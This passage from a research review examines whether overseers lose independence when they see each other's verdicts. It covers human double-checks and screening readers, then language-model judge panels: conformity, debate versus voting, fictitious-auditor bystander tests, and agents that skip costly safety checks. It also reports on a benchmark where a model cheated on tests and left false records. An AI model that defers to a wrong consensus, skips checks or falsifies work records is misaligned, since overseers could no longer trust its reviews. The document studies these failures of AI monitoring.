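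Older studies often report only outcomes. *Oncology nurses’ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites a classic comparison that found 2.12 errors per 1,000 drugs with double checks and 2.98 with single checks. If nothing else differed, the second nurse prevented about 29% of the errors that would have got past one nurse. That is a small reduction for a second person's work, but the second nurse may have barely looked or already heard the answer, or the remaining errors may have been hard for anyone to see. *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* cites a systematic review that found too little evidence to say whether double checks reduce errors. Most of the studies in that review had not established whether the checks were independent.

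### Second readers in breast screening

Breast-screening programmes in much of Europe have two specialists read each woman's mammograms and decide whether to recall her for more tests. Their computer systems record both decisions, and researchers can often find out years later whether the woman had cancer. In England, the software can hide the first reader's decision from the second. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) compared blinded and unblinded second readings using records of 1,119,191 women at 43 screening centres. The second reader was blind to the first decision for 34% of the women.

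When the first reader recommended a recall at a woman's first screening, the second reader did too 74.7% of the time if they could see the first reader's decision and 69.8% if they could not. When the first reader saw nothing wrong, the second recommended a recall 2.32% of the time if they could see the decision and 2.33% if they could not.

The second pair of figures matters more for free riding, because a reader who relaxed after seeing a colleague's all-clear should have found fewer problems in those mammograms. There was no sign of this. Only recalls influenced second readers, and a recall is more like the code reviewers' comments than a bare approval. Cooper and colleagues didn't measure how anyone read the images, so the records can't show whether second readers looked harder after a recall or simply deferred to it.

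At all these centres, disagreements went to a third reader or a group. An unblinded second reader who went along with a doubtful recall could prevent that extra review. After arbitration, centres recalled 3.96% of women when second readers were blind and 4.16% when they weren't. Of the recalled women, 22.1% had cancer when second readers were blind and 20.6% when they weren't. The share of all women found to have cancer was nearly the same (0.88% and 0.86%).

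Blinding probably doesn't explain all of the difference. First readers also recalled fewer women when the second reader was going to be blinded, even though first readers never had another reader's decision to look at. Most centres used only one arrangement, so the centres that used blinding may have had different staff or patients. However, the overall recall rate showed a similar pattern within six centres that used both arrangements, so differences between centres are less likely to be the whole explanation.

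Dutch second readers may well have given less scrutiny or less weight to their own doubts after seeing an all-clear, which the English ones apparently didn't. In a study by Klompenhouwer and colleagues, which Cooper and colleagues summarise, a Dutch programme recalled a woman if either reader wanted to. It detected 83% of cancers and recalled 3.3% of women when second readers were blind to the first reader's verdict, compared with 76% and 2.9% when they could see it. Under that rule, a second reader who defers to a recall changes nothing, so the extra recalls must have come from women whom the first reader had passed, unless first readers themselves behaved differently.

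Scottish records suggest that deference depends on who read first. de Vries, Staff and colleagues (2023), in *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*, examined 83,265 cases from a service where the second reader starts blind but can choose to see the first opinion. Pairs agreed more when the first reader had more experience, but less when the second reader had more experience. This pattern looks like deference, because if experienced readers were merely more accurate, experience in either position should have increased agreement. However, it comes from only 11 readers, whose 81 pairings overlapped heavily.

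The Estimize logs recorded whether people looked at others' opinions, but nobody recorded whether the Scottish readers had looked at the first opinion, so De Vries and colleagues infer influence from matching verdicts. They found no link between agreement and the cancer detection rate, but they lacked data on cancers that appeared between screenings, which would have revealed some of the cancers that readers missed. Earlier programmes had even less data. *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening*, a study from before the Dutch service went digital, couldn't rule out that the first report had influenced second readers, and anticipated a system that would automatically store each reader's own score.

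### A trial that looked for herding in peer review

Academic conferences keep reviewers' first scores, their messages to each other and their final scores. At ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, reviewers write separate reviews, then read one another's and discuss the paper. *A Large Scale Randomized Controlled Trial on Herding in Peer-Review Discussions* (Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues, 2020) used such records from ICML 2020 to test whether whoever opens the discussion pulls the others towards her view.

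They chose 1,544 borderline papers on which the reviewers disagreed. For about half of them, chosen at random, they asked the most positive reviewer to start the discussion and later asked the most negative one to join in. For the rest, they reversed the order. Reviewers didn't know about the experiment. The requests worked fairly well. The most positive reviewer started 53% of discussions in the first group and 9% in the second. On a scale of 1 to 6, the reviewers who started discussions had given the paper an average score of 4.03 in the first group and 2.76 in the second.

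The conference accepted 21% of papers in the first group and 25% of the others, whereas herding should have raised acceptances in the first group. The difference could easily be due to chance, with a 95% confidence interval from 8 points lower to 1 point higher. The requests changed who opened in only about 44% of cases, so the effect of having a positive rather than a negative opener could be somewhat larger, but probably no more than 2 or 3 points in the direction of herding. Average scores changed by the same tiny amount in both groups.

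Stelmakh and colleagues had good reason to expect an effect, because in earlier experiments the first proposal in a discussion had predicted the group's decision better than members' initial opinions did. But in some of those experiments the first speaker had volunteered, and volunteers may be more forceful. The ICML reviewers had also committed to a written opinion before the discussion, an arrangement that tended to protect groups in the crowd experiments.

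The trial provides little evidence about free riding, because the reviewers had finished most of their work before they saw anyone else's. It also doesn't rule out that visible reviews have an influence. Reviewers in both groups could read all the reviews before anyone spoke, and their scores did move closer together, by about the same amount whoever spoke first. The records don't measure how carefully anyone had read the paper.

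Reviewers' scores can move closer together without getting better. Stelmakh and colleagues cite a study by Hofer and colleagues (2000) in which pairs of reviewers judged the quality of hospital care. Discussion increased agreement within each pair, but not between pairs who had judged the same cases.

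## What language-model judges do when they see each other's verdicts

Researchers can test the same language-model judge on the same item many times, with other verdicts hidden, displayed or invented, because the model doesn't remember earlier trials as a person might. In these experiments, they record which verdicts change but not how much work goes into each. A judge that changes its verdict has usually already done a check, so the results provide evidence about herding and conformity but little about skipped checks.

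### Shared errors in blind panels

Judges with similar training may make the same mistakes even in a blind panel. The effective number of judges measures how much information the panel loses as a result. It equals n/[1 + (n − 1)ρ], where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors, and it can't exceed 1/ρ however large the panel is.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli had nine models from seven families read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decide whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. An answer counted as correct if most of 100 people had chosen it. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes the nine judges worth about 2.2 independent ones. At that correlation, a panel of any size would be worth less than 2.6. The majority was right on 72% of the pairs, about the same as the best single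 model, while independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. Giving the better models more weight closed little of that gap.

Some of these errors are debatable, because Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which people disagree. If people split 55 to 45 and all nine models choose the minority's answer, that counts as nine errors. But most of the shortfall remained after Kohli allowed for how much people disagreed about each pair.

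Hossain and colleagues found that their ten judges were worth about 3.5 independent ones. Those ten were five small open models, each used with two different prompts. The study also tested frontier models. The table compares three panels on picking the better response in each of 400 pairs.

| Panel | Average accuracy of one judge | Effective number | Majority right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten judges from five small models | 63% | 3.8 | 60% |
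| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 1.4 | 93% |
| Six frontier and five small models | 78% | 3.8 | 92% |

Although the three frontier models come from different companies, they tended to make their few mistakes on the same items, and their errors had a correlation of 0.56. They were still far more accurate as a panel than the ten small judges, so the effective number alone doesn't show how accurate a panel is. On a set of safety comparisons that were much harder for the frontier models, the mixed panel did best, with 71% against their 68%.

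Agreement among correlated judges is also a poor sign of truth. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) reports on judges that predicted the results of A/B tests, in which a company tries two versions of something on its users. Sixteen votes carried about as much information as two independent ones, and judges agreed with each other three to four times more strongly than with the real outcomes. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) clarified the parts of a scoring guide that five judges had applied differently. On one of three datasets, the judges then agreed more with each other but no more with human experts.

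A blind panel of this kind has less independence to lose when its members start to see each other's verdicts. Hiding verdicts can at most preserve whatever independence the judges already have.

### One look at the other verdicts

Shu's seven judges each gave a blind verdict on each of the 600 programs, then reconsidered it in three more rounds, each time after seeing the others' latest verdicts. Those verdicts were unnamed and in random order, and each came with up to 400 characters of reasoning. Shu determined whether each program was correct by running it against a full set of tests. The table covers the 291 programs that received readable verdicts from all seven judges in every round.

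| Round | Unanimous verdicts | 4–3 splits | Individual verdicts changed | Majority right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | 39.5% | 10 | – | 91.8% |
| First with peers | 95.2% | 2 | 11.8% | 92.4% |
| Second with peers | 98.6% | 0 | 0.7% | 92.4% |
| Third with peers | 99.3% | 0 | 0.1% | 92.4% |

Nearly all of the disagreement disappeared in one round. The majority verdict changed from wrong to right on two programs and from right to wrong on none. In a smaller test with mathematics problems, unanimity similarly rose from 74% to 97% in one round, and unanimous errors rose from one to seven out of 141.

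Shu also tested whether an outside check could still correct the panel. The check ran a fixed fifth of the tests on each program, and its result replaced one judge's vote. Replacing one vote can change the outcome only when the panel has split 4–3. Shu replaced each judge's vote in turn, making 2,037 substitutions per round. Eight substitutions in the blind round changed the decision, each time for the better, and none did in any later round.

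The eight corrections came from only two programs, four from each, because replacing any of the four judges in a wrong 4–3 majority reverses the verdict. Discussion also corrected two programs, so it improved accuracy on these 291 programs at least as much as the extra vote did. But the panel lost the chance for an extra vote to correct anything more.

Disagreement can also warn that a verdict may be wrong, but on these programs the warning was weak. The blind majority was wrong on 16 of 176 split votes (9%) and 8 of 115 unanimous ones (7%). After three rounds, 22 of 289 unanimous verdicts were wrong (8%). Unanimity was almost as reliable as before because unanimous blind verdicts had been only slightly more reliable than split ones. Shu emphasises that 16 of the blind majority's 24 errors came with a split vote, whereas all 22 errors in the last round were unanimous, but most blind votes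 were split whether the majority was right or wrong.

Close votes were a better warning of error among all 600 programs. The blind majority was right on 65% of the 4–3 splits and 86% of the rest. Most of those close cases are missing from the table above, because one unreadable reply from any judge removed a program. In the first round with peers, 277 of the 600 dropped out. The blind panel had split 4–3 on 31% of these, compared with 4% of the programs that remained. Its majority had been right on 71% of the programs that dropped out and 92% of those that remained.

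One model, Doubao-Seed-1.6, contributed to 256 of the 277 losses. Shu repeated the analysis without it and again found that disagreement vanished in one round, but the repeat covered only 298 programs and did not bring back the hard cases. The judges might have converged more slowly on those cases, or converged on the wrong answer more often. The experiment therefore doesn't show what happens to disagreement on hard cases, where it is most useful.

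### Reconsidering without peers

Much of the convergence didn't require peers. Shu reran the first peer round in several ways, all starting from the same blind verdicts, and compared the results on 280 programs.

| What each judge received | Unanimous verdicts |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet (blind verdicts) | 43% |
| A request to take a second careful look | 84% |
| Random verdicts with stock reasons | 78% |
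| The peers' real verdicts without reasons | 90% |
| The peers' real verdicts with reasons | 94% |

The second look alone produced 79.6% of the rise in unanimity that the full exchange did, and bare verdicts produced 91.5%. Most of these programs were correct, so judges who had wrongly found a fault may have withdrawn it when they looked again, correcting their own mistakes without deferring to anyone. This would also explain why agreement rose so much while the majority's accuracy hardly changed, since the majority had been right about most of these programs from the start.

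This control changes how we should read two of Shu's other results. Of the verdicts that judges changed after seeing their peers' verdicts, 96% moved towards the majority they were shown. Judges correcting lone mistakes would have moved in that direction too. When the displayed verdicts were random, 90% of changes still followed the majority, which Shu takes as a sign that judges track whatever they see. But each random verdict had an 82% chance of being "correct", so six of them would show a majority for "correct" about 92% of the time and a majority for "incorrect" only about 1% of the time. A judge that ignored them and changed its verdict from "incorrect" to "correct" would nearly always seem to have followed the majority.

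The better evidence of peer influence is the rise from 84% to 90% when judges saw real verdicts, and to 94% when they also saw reasons. The second increase is small but statistically detectable. The arguments themselves may not have caused it, because adding reasons also made the prompt longer and changed its format.

*Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) separated the effect of reconsidering from that of peer influence on a larger scale. Five copies of GPT-4o answered 4,900 multiple-choice questions and disagreed on 1,040. Each copy answered those 1,040 again under three conditions: alone, after seeing the other copies' answers, and after seeing those answers with full reasoning. The copies changed 37% of their answers when they reconsidered alone.

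Among the answers that stayed the same under this control, 29% changed to a peer's answer when the copy saw the others' choices. Hao and colleagues call these cases strict conformity. Some may still be due to chance, because each condition was run only once. On another set of questions, the same model gave different answers to identical prompts 22% of the time. The rate at which models change their answers without seeing their peers' also varies widely, from 12% for one model to 74% for another, so a result without this control is weak evidence of peer influence.

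Models may conform even without a peer present. In *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026), models abandoned correct answers 66.5% of the time after reading an unattributed statement that the answer was some other option, compared with 10.3% when asked again without one. A correct statement produced about as many corrections. Models changed their answers much less when the statement named an option that didn't exist. Removing names from a panel's verdicts, as Shu did, therefore leaves much of the verdicts' influence in place.

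### When the majority is wrong

The experiments above mostly used mistakes that models made on their own. Other experiments use peers scripted to always be wrong. These show how far peers can sway a judge, but they exaggerate the harm to an ordinary panel, because most real majorities are right.

*Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) tested 23 models. On a broad knowledge test, they reversed 11% of their correct answers after seeing one peer's wrong answer, and 23% after seeing four peers agree on a wrong answer. A single correct peer among wrong ones reduced the damage by 7.5 percentage points on that test and 16 on another.

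Kumarappan and Mujoo (2026), in *Not Just RLHF*, got much larger effects from one small model, Llama-3.1-8B. They asked it 400 questions in history, government and philosophy that it could answer confidently, and included three arguments for the same wrong answer in each prompt. The model switched its answer on 36% of questions when the arguments appeared as three unlabelled perspectives, and on 81% when a final line added that all three agreed. Naming the models behind the arguments didn't increase the rate further.

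Where the arguments appeared also mattered. When Kumarappan and Mujoo presented them as output from a software tool, the model switched on 98% of questions, and deliberately weak arguments worked just as well. The main test made the model give an answer letter immediately, with no chance to work through the question, so a judge that writes out its reasoning first may resist better. In the same study, one peer arguing for the correct answer reduced switching by 54 to 73 percentage points.

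Kumarappan and Mujoo compared four families of models before and after the training that makes chatbots agreeable, which many people blame for this behaviour. In 10 of 12 comparisons, the models gave in at least as often before that training as after it. Training a judge to be less eager to please may therefore not be enough to stop it from giving in.

In *Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels*, Hu and Qu had six small and medium-sized models judge whether content was safe, then judge it again after reading the verdicts of six invented peers. When the peers abstained, a majority of the six models wrongly flagged 43% of harmless items. When all the peers wrongly called an item unsafe, the average model flagged 87.5% of harmless items, but majority voting raised the error rate to 100% because at least four of the six models were wrong on every item.

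The models' individual error rates under pressure were high enough to predict this failure even if their errors had been independent. The peers' verdicts damaged the panel mainly by making each member less accurate. The effective number of judges wouldn't show this loss of accuracy, because it measures only how errors overlap.

The same models were much less likely to follow a false reassurance. When peers urged them to switch, they went from "safe" to "unsafe" 75% of the time, but from "unsafe" to "safe" only 17% of the time. The panel's rate of missing harmful content rose only slightly, from 6.3% to 7.7%. Free riding threatens oversight mainly when overseers approve something without checking it, and in this test the judges adopted their peers' approvals far less often than their alarms. This may be specific to safety questions, where training encourages caution. Shu's judges, who were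 looking for bugs, often gave up their objections.

### What happens inside a model that gives in

Ni and Zou (2026), in *Silent Dissent*, examined models' internal activity to find out whether models that give in have really changed their minds. They used facts with an unstated middle step. For example, to name the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia stands, a model has to get from the building to Spain and then to Madrid. After the model answered correctly, three scripted peers all gave a wrong answer, such as Rome, and the model answered again.

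Ni and Zou used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into words to look for the missing step at the moment the model began its second answer. In three of four models, the original step was still detectable when the model gave the peers' answer. Averaged over the layers they examined, the original step was among the tool's top 100 words 85, 22 and 24 percentage points more often than an unrelated step. The fourth model, Llama-3.1-8B, showed almost no trace of the original step unless the researchers hid the model's earlier answer.

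This shows that the models still computed part of the route to the correct answer, but not that they still believed that answer. A person who defers to two better-informed colleagues can still remember her own reasoning, so the finding is compatible with herding as well as conformity. When Ni and Zou artificially strengthened the original step, the original answer came back in some cases in two models, but there was no effect in the other two.

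One model gave in to the peers on 8% of questions when it could see its own earlier answer and on 89% when it couldn't, but hiding the earlier answer made another model give in less. Whether a judge sees its own previous verdict may therefore matter as much as whether it sees anyone else's.

In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) tested when models change their answers by interrupting three small models just after they had read their peers' messages and forcing an immediate answer. Among responses that ended in a changed answer, the forced answer already matched the new one in 49% to 65% of cases, compared with 13% to 35% when models reconsidered without peers. The reasoning a judge writes after seeing other verdicts may therefore be a justification for a choice it has already made.

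The peers' reasoning still had an effect, and in one model it moved the answer about twice as far as their bare answers did. In all three models, a peer's stated track record carried more weight than its credentials. These are sensible ways to herd, but a panel can benefit from them only if the reasoning is sound and the track records are accurate.

### Debate compared with voting

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) found that panels of language models scored higher on average when they took a majority vote than when they debated. It compared the two methods on seven tests, with five copies of the same small model in each panel. Copies of Qwen2.5-7B averaged 72% alone, 77% with a majority vote and 74% in the best form of debate. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 62%, 72% and 70%. If judges improve by reading each other's arguments, the panels that debated should have beaten those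 that voted.

One arithmetic test strongly affects these averages. On it, the Qwen panel scored 99% by voting and 76% in the debate format that did best overall. On the other six tests, voting and that format both averaged 73%. With Llama, voting still led by about two points on those six. Only one of the tests, picking which of two responses people had preferred, resembles an overseer's work, and no method scored above 54% on it, hardly better than guessing.

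Choi and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation for why debate adds so little. They represent a judge's belief as a set of counts, one for each possible answer. A judge with counts of 3 for the right answer and 2 for a wrong one gives the right answer 60% of the time. In each round, the judge sees five answers, including its own, and adds one to the count for each answer it sees. If all five judges are right 60% of the time, an average round adds 3 to the right count and 2 to the wrong one, so the counts become 6 and 4 and the judge's chance of being right is still 60%.

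In any one debate, the judge's belief in the right answer might rise to 80% after it sees five right answers, or fall to 40% after it sees one, but these changes cancel out on average. Choi and colleagues prove that when the judges are alike, a judge's belief in the right answer is a *martingale*, meaning that its expected next value equals its current value. Debate then makes the judges agree more without making them more accurate. The proof assumes that a right answer is no more persuasive than a wrong one, which supporters of debate deny.

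Choi and colleagues tested what would happen if that assumption failed. When they used the answer key to stop judges from abandoning a right answer, the Qwen panel's score after three rounds rose from 71% to 83%. They also tried a method that needs no answer key, making each judge adopt the previous round's majority answer 30% of the time. This raised the score to 76%, about what simple voting had already achieved. Copying more helped because the majority answer was more reliable than the conclusions judges drew from each other's arguments.

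Hao and colleagues found evidence that correct answers are somewhat more persuasive than wrong ones. Copies that had been wrong adopted the right answer in 33% of cases where a correct peer was available. Copies that had been right adopted a wrong answer in 24% of cases, adjusted for how many peers supported their original answer. With full reasoning, the figures were 40% and 32%.

These improvements didn't carry over to the group's decisions. On the questions where the copies had disagreed, individual accuracy was 42% after they reconsidered alone and 46% after they saw full reasoning. But over all 4,900 questions, the majority was right 77.35% of the time either way. Compared with reconsidering alone, seeing full reasoning corrected the majority on 107 questions and made it wrong on another 107, and it used 57% more text. The benefit was limited partly because about half of the copies that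 were firmly wrong had no correct peer to learn from.

Smaller models seem to do no better. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) found that panels of ten copies used two to three times as much text when they debated as when each copy revised its answer alone, with equal or lower accuracy. They tested two of their three models on only 100 questions per subject, too few to detect modest differences. In *SLMJury* (2026), small models judged whether answers were correct. When three copies of one model initially disagreed, wrong peers swayed the correct one in 35% to 40% of cases, although overall accuracy fell by less than a point.

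The way models exchange views can affect whether they revise their answers correctly. In *Beyond Answer Sharing* (2026), models debating competition mathematics in the ordinary way abandoned correct answers more readily than they corrected wrong ones. Giving each model targeted advice shifted revisions towards corrections in all six comparisons. This fits the crowd experiments, in which reasons helped most when others could check them.

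### What a unanimous verdict means afterwards

Batra and colleagues had three copies of a model debate for twelve rounds and compared them with copies that reconsidered just as often without seeing each other's answers. On questions where the copies had first disagreed, 94% to 99% of the debating groups ended up unanimous, compared with about 36% of the groups that didn't debate. The effective number of voters was between 1.02 and 1.07 with debate and between 1.70 and 2.10 without it.

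An effective number near one after a discussion is not necessarily a bad sign, because three judges who pooled their evidence perfectly would always agree, and each would be more accurate than before. In Batra and colleagues' shorter, three-round debates, however, the majority after debate was only about one percentage point more accurate than the first blind vote in two models, and not detectably more accurate in the third. When a 2–1 split became unanimous, the group settled on the original majority's answer 73% to 83% of the time.

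Unanimous errors were also 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points more common than when the judges reconsidered alone. Sending only disputed items for further review would therefore miss more mistakes, even though the panel's decisions were no less accurate.

Models sometimes still disagree after debating. He, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Minority Sentinel*, had three different models debate 1,754 questions for two rounds, and 39% of the final votes were still split 2–1. They had given the models different roles, including one that told the model to resist conformity, which may have helped preserve the disagreement. The lone dissenter was right in about a quarter of the split votes.

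Using that disagreement was harder than preserving it. When He and colleagues had another language model read the debates and decide whether to side with the dissenter, it corrected 70 wrong majority answers but overturned 94 correct ones. A simple statistical program, trained on how the debaters had behaved, corrected 39 and wrongly overturned 9. The program raised accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, or by 1.1 when it used the same cut-off for every set of questions. It had to be trained on examples with known answers, which an organisation may not have for the work its panel judges.

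Seeing each other's verdicts has little consistent effect on a panel's accuracy when the judges make ordinary mistakes, but it can do serious damage when a wrong majority forms first. Its effect on disagreement is much larger, although a private second look can also remove much of the disagreement. How much this changes the meaning of a unanimous verdict depends on how informative agreement was to begin with. In Shu's 291 programs, it was hardly informative. In Kohli's blind panel, unanimous verdicts were right 91% of the time and split ones 63%. If discussion had moved every judge to the majority verdict on every item, all the verdicts would have been unanimous, but only 72% would have been right. Only a record of the first blind verdicts would then show which had originally been unanimous and which had been split.

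## Whether AI judges and human debate judges put in less effort

Researchers can investigate whether a language-model judge skips its check by measuring how much text it generates while reasoning, how many files it opens, how many tests it runs, or how much time and money it uses.

### What effort means for a language model

These measures can give different results. *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (2026) compared AI agents that tried to reproduce the results of social-science papers. The best agent, which used GPT-5.4, made more than twice as many tool calls as the others (a tool call is a request to run code or open a file, for example). The comparison was very different when the researchers weighted the calls by the amount of text they involved.

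Few studies compare an agent's effort when it can see other agents' work and when it can't. *AI Agents with Human-Like Collaborative Tools* (2025) gave agents running Claude Sonnet 3.7 a shared social tool that was either empty or filled. They wrote 8% more text when it was filled, but 23% less when they also had a journal. These agents were solving problems, not judging answers, and an agent that writes less may have found something useful rather than put in less effort.

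It is also unclear why a model would try to save effort. A person who skips a check saves time, but a model doesn't get tired or pay for its computing. It may still act as if it had effort to save if its training favoured short answers or its instructions penalised each check. Otherwise, a model that checks less when others have checked may only be repeating a pattern from its training, and changing its share of the benefit might not affect how much it checks.

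### The bystander experiment

Shehata and Li (2026), in *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, tested whether models stop reasoning for themselves when they believe that other AI auditors are involved. Each task hid three linked facts among irrelevant log entries, and the model had to follow the links to find the correct ID. The prompt always included a wrong ID as a preliminary guess. They placed this puzzle in 100 texts from each of three benchmarks (GAIA, SWE-bench and Multi-Challenge) and ran three models with 25 line-ups of auditors, for a total of 22,500 runs.

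One line-up had no auditors. In the others, Shehata and Li told the model that one, two, three or five named AI auditors would evaluate its answer and correct any errors, though none actually took part. A single auditor expressed no opinion, but when there were two or more, the model also read that they had unanimously agreed on the wrong ID. The table shows how often each model found the correct ID without adopting the wrong one.

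| Model and background text | No auditors | One, no opinion | Two, agreeing | Five, agreeing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, GAIA | 100% | 96% | 43% | 53% |
| GPT-5.4, SWE-bench | 100% | 97% | 23% | 37% |
| GPT-5.4, Multi-Challenge | 98% | 25% | 9% | 8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, GAIA | 97% | 95% | 59% | 76% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, SWE-bench | 100% | 100% | 83% | 95% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Multi-Challenge | 87% | 83% | 59% | 76% |
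| Claude Sonnet 4.6, GAIA | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, SWE-bench | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Multi-Challenge | 52% | 51% | 50% | 51% |

Shehata and Li conclude that GPT-5.4 can withstand fewer than two auditors. But going from one auditor to two also added the claim that the auditors agreed, and no run had a single auditor endorse the wrong ID. In most cases accuracy was higher with five auditors than with two, although it should have kept falling if responsibility were spreading across a larger group. The line-ups also differed in which auditors they named and in what order. Reversing the order of the same two auditors raised GPT-5.4's accuracy on the GAIA texts from 37% to 61%. The results are therefore better evidence that a declared consensus sways models than that a larger group reduces their effort.

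The single silent auditor is a better test of whether a model does less when it expects someone else to check. In eight of the nine cases, accuracy changed by no more than four points, much like the human inspectors who worked just as well when they expected a second inspection. The exception was GPT-5.4 on the Multi-Challenge texts, where accuracy fell from 98% to 25%. It adopted the wrong ID in only 7% of those runs, so in about two-thirds of them it failed without copying anybody. This result looks most like loafing, but it appeared with only one model and one set of texts.

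Shehata and Li distinguish two ways of failing. A model may work out the right answer and report the auditors' answer anyway, or it may never do the reasoning. To separate them, another company's model scored each written chain of reasoning from 1 to 5 for how many of the three facts it cited. Dividing the average score by 5 gives a measure of the reasoning's validity, and subtracting accuracy gives what they call the sovereignty gap. For GPT-5.4 on the SWE-bench texts with two auditors, this is

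3.40/5 − 0.23 = 0.45.

They interpret a large positive gap as a sign that the model found the correct answer and then suppressed it. That conclusion is too strong to draw from averages, because a model can cite some of the facts without following the chain to the end. Reasoning that cites nothing also scores 1, which counts as 0.2 on this measure. GPT-5.4 scored 4.94 without auditors, so it also wrote down less of the evidence when it faced a consensus. Both kinds of failure may have occurred.

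Gemini's results are easier to interpret. On the SWE-bench texts, its accuracy fell from 100% to 83% with two auditors, while its evidence score rose slightly, from 4.63 to 4.72. It seems to have put in just as much effort but sometimes followed the auditors anyway, which is herding or conformity.

On the GAIA texts, GPT-5.4 scored only 1.07 for evidence even with no auditors, when all its answers were right, so it must have reasoned without writing it down. Shehata and Li acknowledge that unwritten reasoning looks the same as no reasoning, so a low score is informative only if the model normally writes out its reasoning. Counting the tokens (pieces of text) that each model generated in private reasoning, where the provider reports them, would have been a useful second measure.

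Because the auditors' consensus was always wrong, the best strategy was to ignore it. GPT-5.4 could solve nearly every puzzle alone, so its deference was clearly a mistake. Claude solved only about half of the Multi-Challenge puzzles. If the auditors had been right nine times in ten, Claude would have scored 38 percentage points lower by ignoring them than by following them. The experiment can't show whether Claude would listen to reliable auditors, or whether any of the models would check less after learning that the auditors were usually right, which is when the economic models predict the most free riding.

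### Agents that leave work to others

Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, gave models a price for checking. Two agents each choose from a list of options, one of which is secretly unsafe. Only the other agent can discover which one, by paying a cost k and giving up a reward of 0.35 for its own work. In one version, a scripted partner ensured that the team succeeded if the model paid for the check and failed if it didn't. Success was worth 1 in total, and the model received a share α of it. Checking therefore paid the model only if

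α > 0.35 + k.

At a cost of 0.10, the model needs at least 45% of the benefit. The team as a whole gains from the check at any cost below 0.65.

GPT-5.6 Sol followed this rule closely, never checking when its share was slightly too small and always checking when its share was slightly larger than necessary. Claude Opus 4.8 and Nemotron-3 Ultra also switched near the predicted point. Claude Fable 5 understood the payoffs perfectly but checked in 98% of the decisions where checking left it worse off. In another version without scripted partners, however, Fable checked 56% of the time when checking was free and only 6% when it cost 0.15, so a model that checks at a loss in one setting may not do so in another.

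Malenfant also used an automatic method to improve the prompt for another model, Muse Spark 1.1. Team success rose from 22% to 100%, while checking fell from 51% to 0.3%. The new prompt relied on the fact that the most attractive option was always the unsafe one. Success fell to 12.5% when Malenfant removed this pattern and to zero when he reversed it. An organisation that selects AI judges only for their accuracy on past work could likewise end up with judges that don't check, and might not notice until a new kind of error appeared.

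Public-goods games offer less direct evidence. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven copies of a model play 15 rounds of such a game. In each round, players chose whether to join a group that allowed rewards and punishments or one that didn't. Each player received 20 tokens and decided how many to contribute to their group's pot, which grew by 60% and was then split equally among the group's members. If all seven shared one pot, each token returned only 0.23 tokens to the player who contributed it.

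Two models trained to reason at length, o1-mini and o1-preview, gave five tokens or fewer in 69% and 51% of cases, while four conventional models never gave so little. But o3-mini's average contribution rose from 9.3 tokens at its lowest reasoning setting to 12.6 at its highest, which counts against Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' suggestion that reasoning pushes models towards self-interest. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, found that Qwen 2.5 models kept their contributions steady or raised them over ten rounds, whereas people's declined. Most of these models are older, and keeping tokens in a game is very different from reading a program carelessly.

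Training can also make an agent passive when it gains nothing by being passive. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, studied pairs in which one agent planned the solution to a mathematics problem and the other carried it out. To measure each agent's contribution, they blocked the model's access to one message and recorded how much its predictions for the next message changed. Both agents contributed substantially before training, but afterwards the second often sent blank messages or repeated the plan, and its measured contribution shrank. The pair's score on 500 problems fell from 75.0% to 74.4%, a difference of only three problems.

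Zhang and colleagues trace part of this to a formula that divides the credit for a solution by the number of turns in the conversation. If a two-turn and a four-turn conversation both reach the right answer, each turn in the shorter one gets twice as much credit, so training favours messages that end the conversation early. Removing the division helped but didn't fully solve the problem. The two agents ran the same model and shared the same reward, so neither was exploiting the other. A developer who trains a panel of AI judges together could accidentally produce silent members the same way.

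The most recent evidence comes from *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026), which tested 18 models on taking over work from a weaker model that had cheated on the tests or left a false record. The new model had to check and repair the work, then tell the team. Five leading models passed 81% of these tasks on average, compared with 97% when the earlier work was honest. Gemini 4 Argon passed 98% and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 64%. The scores cover only tasks that each model could solve alone, so lack of ability doesn't explain the failures.

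Another part of the benchmark tested how models handled necessary work that was nobody's job. The same five models passed between 54% and 87% of those tests, and Claude Haiku 5.5 passed 5%. The results show that models often miss unassigned work, but not whether having teammates causes this, because Wu and colleagues didn't vary how many teammates could have acted.

### People who judge debates

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* tested debate with people as both debaters and judges. Each judge answered a question about a short story she hadn't read. Two debaters who had read it argued for different answers, only one of them right, and could show her short quotations from it. The 19 participants all worked for New York University. Twelve were undergraduates on its debate team and six belonged to the research team.

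Judges earned an hourly wage however well they did, but they also competed for a place on a leaderboard. Their score for each debate was

log₂(p) − 0.05t,

where p was the probability they gave to the correct answer and t was the number of times they asked for another round. They learned the correct answer afterwards. One judge decided each debate, and nobody judged two questions about the same story, so that information from one debate couldn't influence another.

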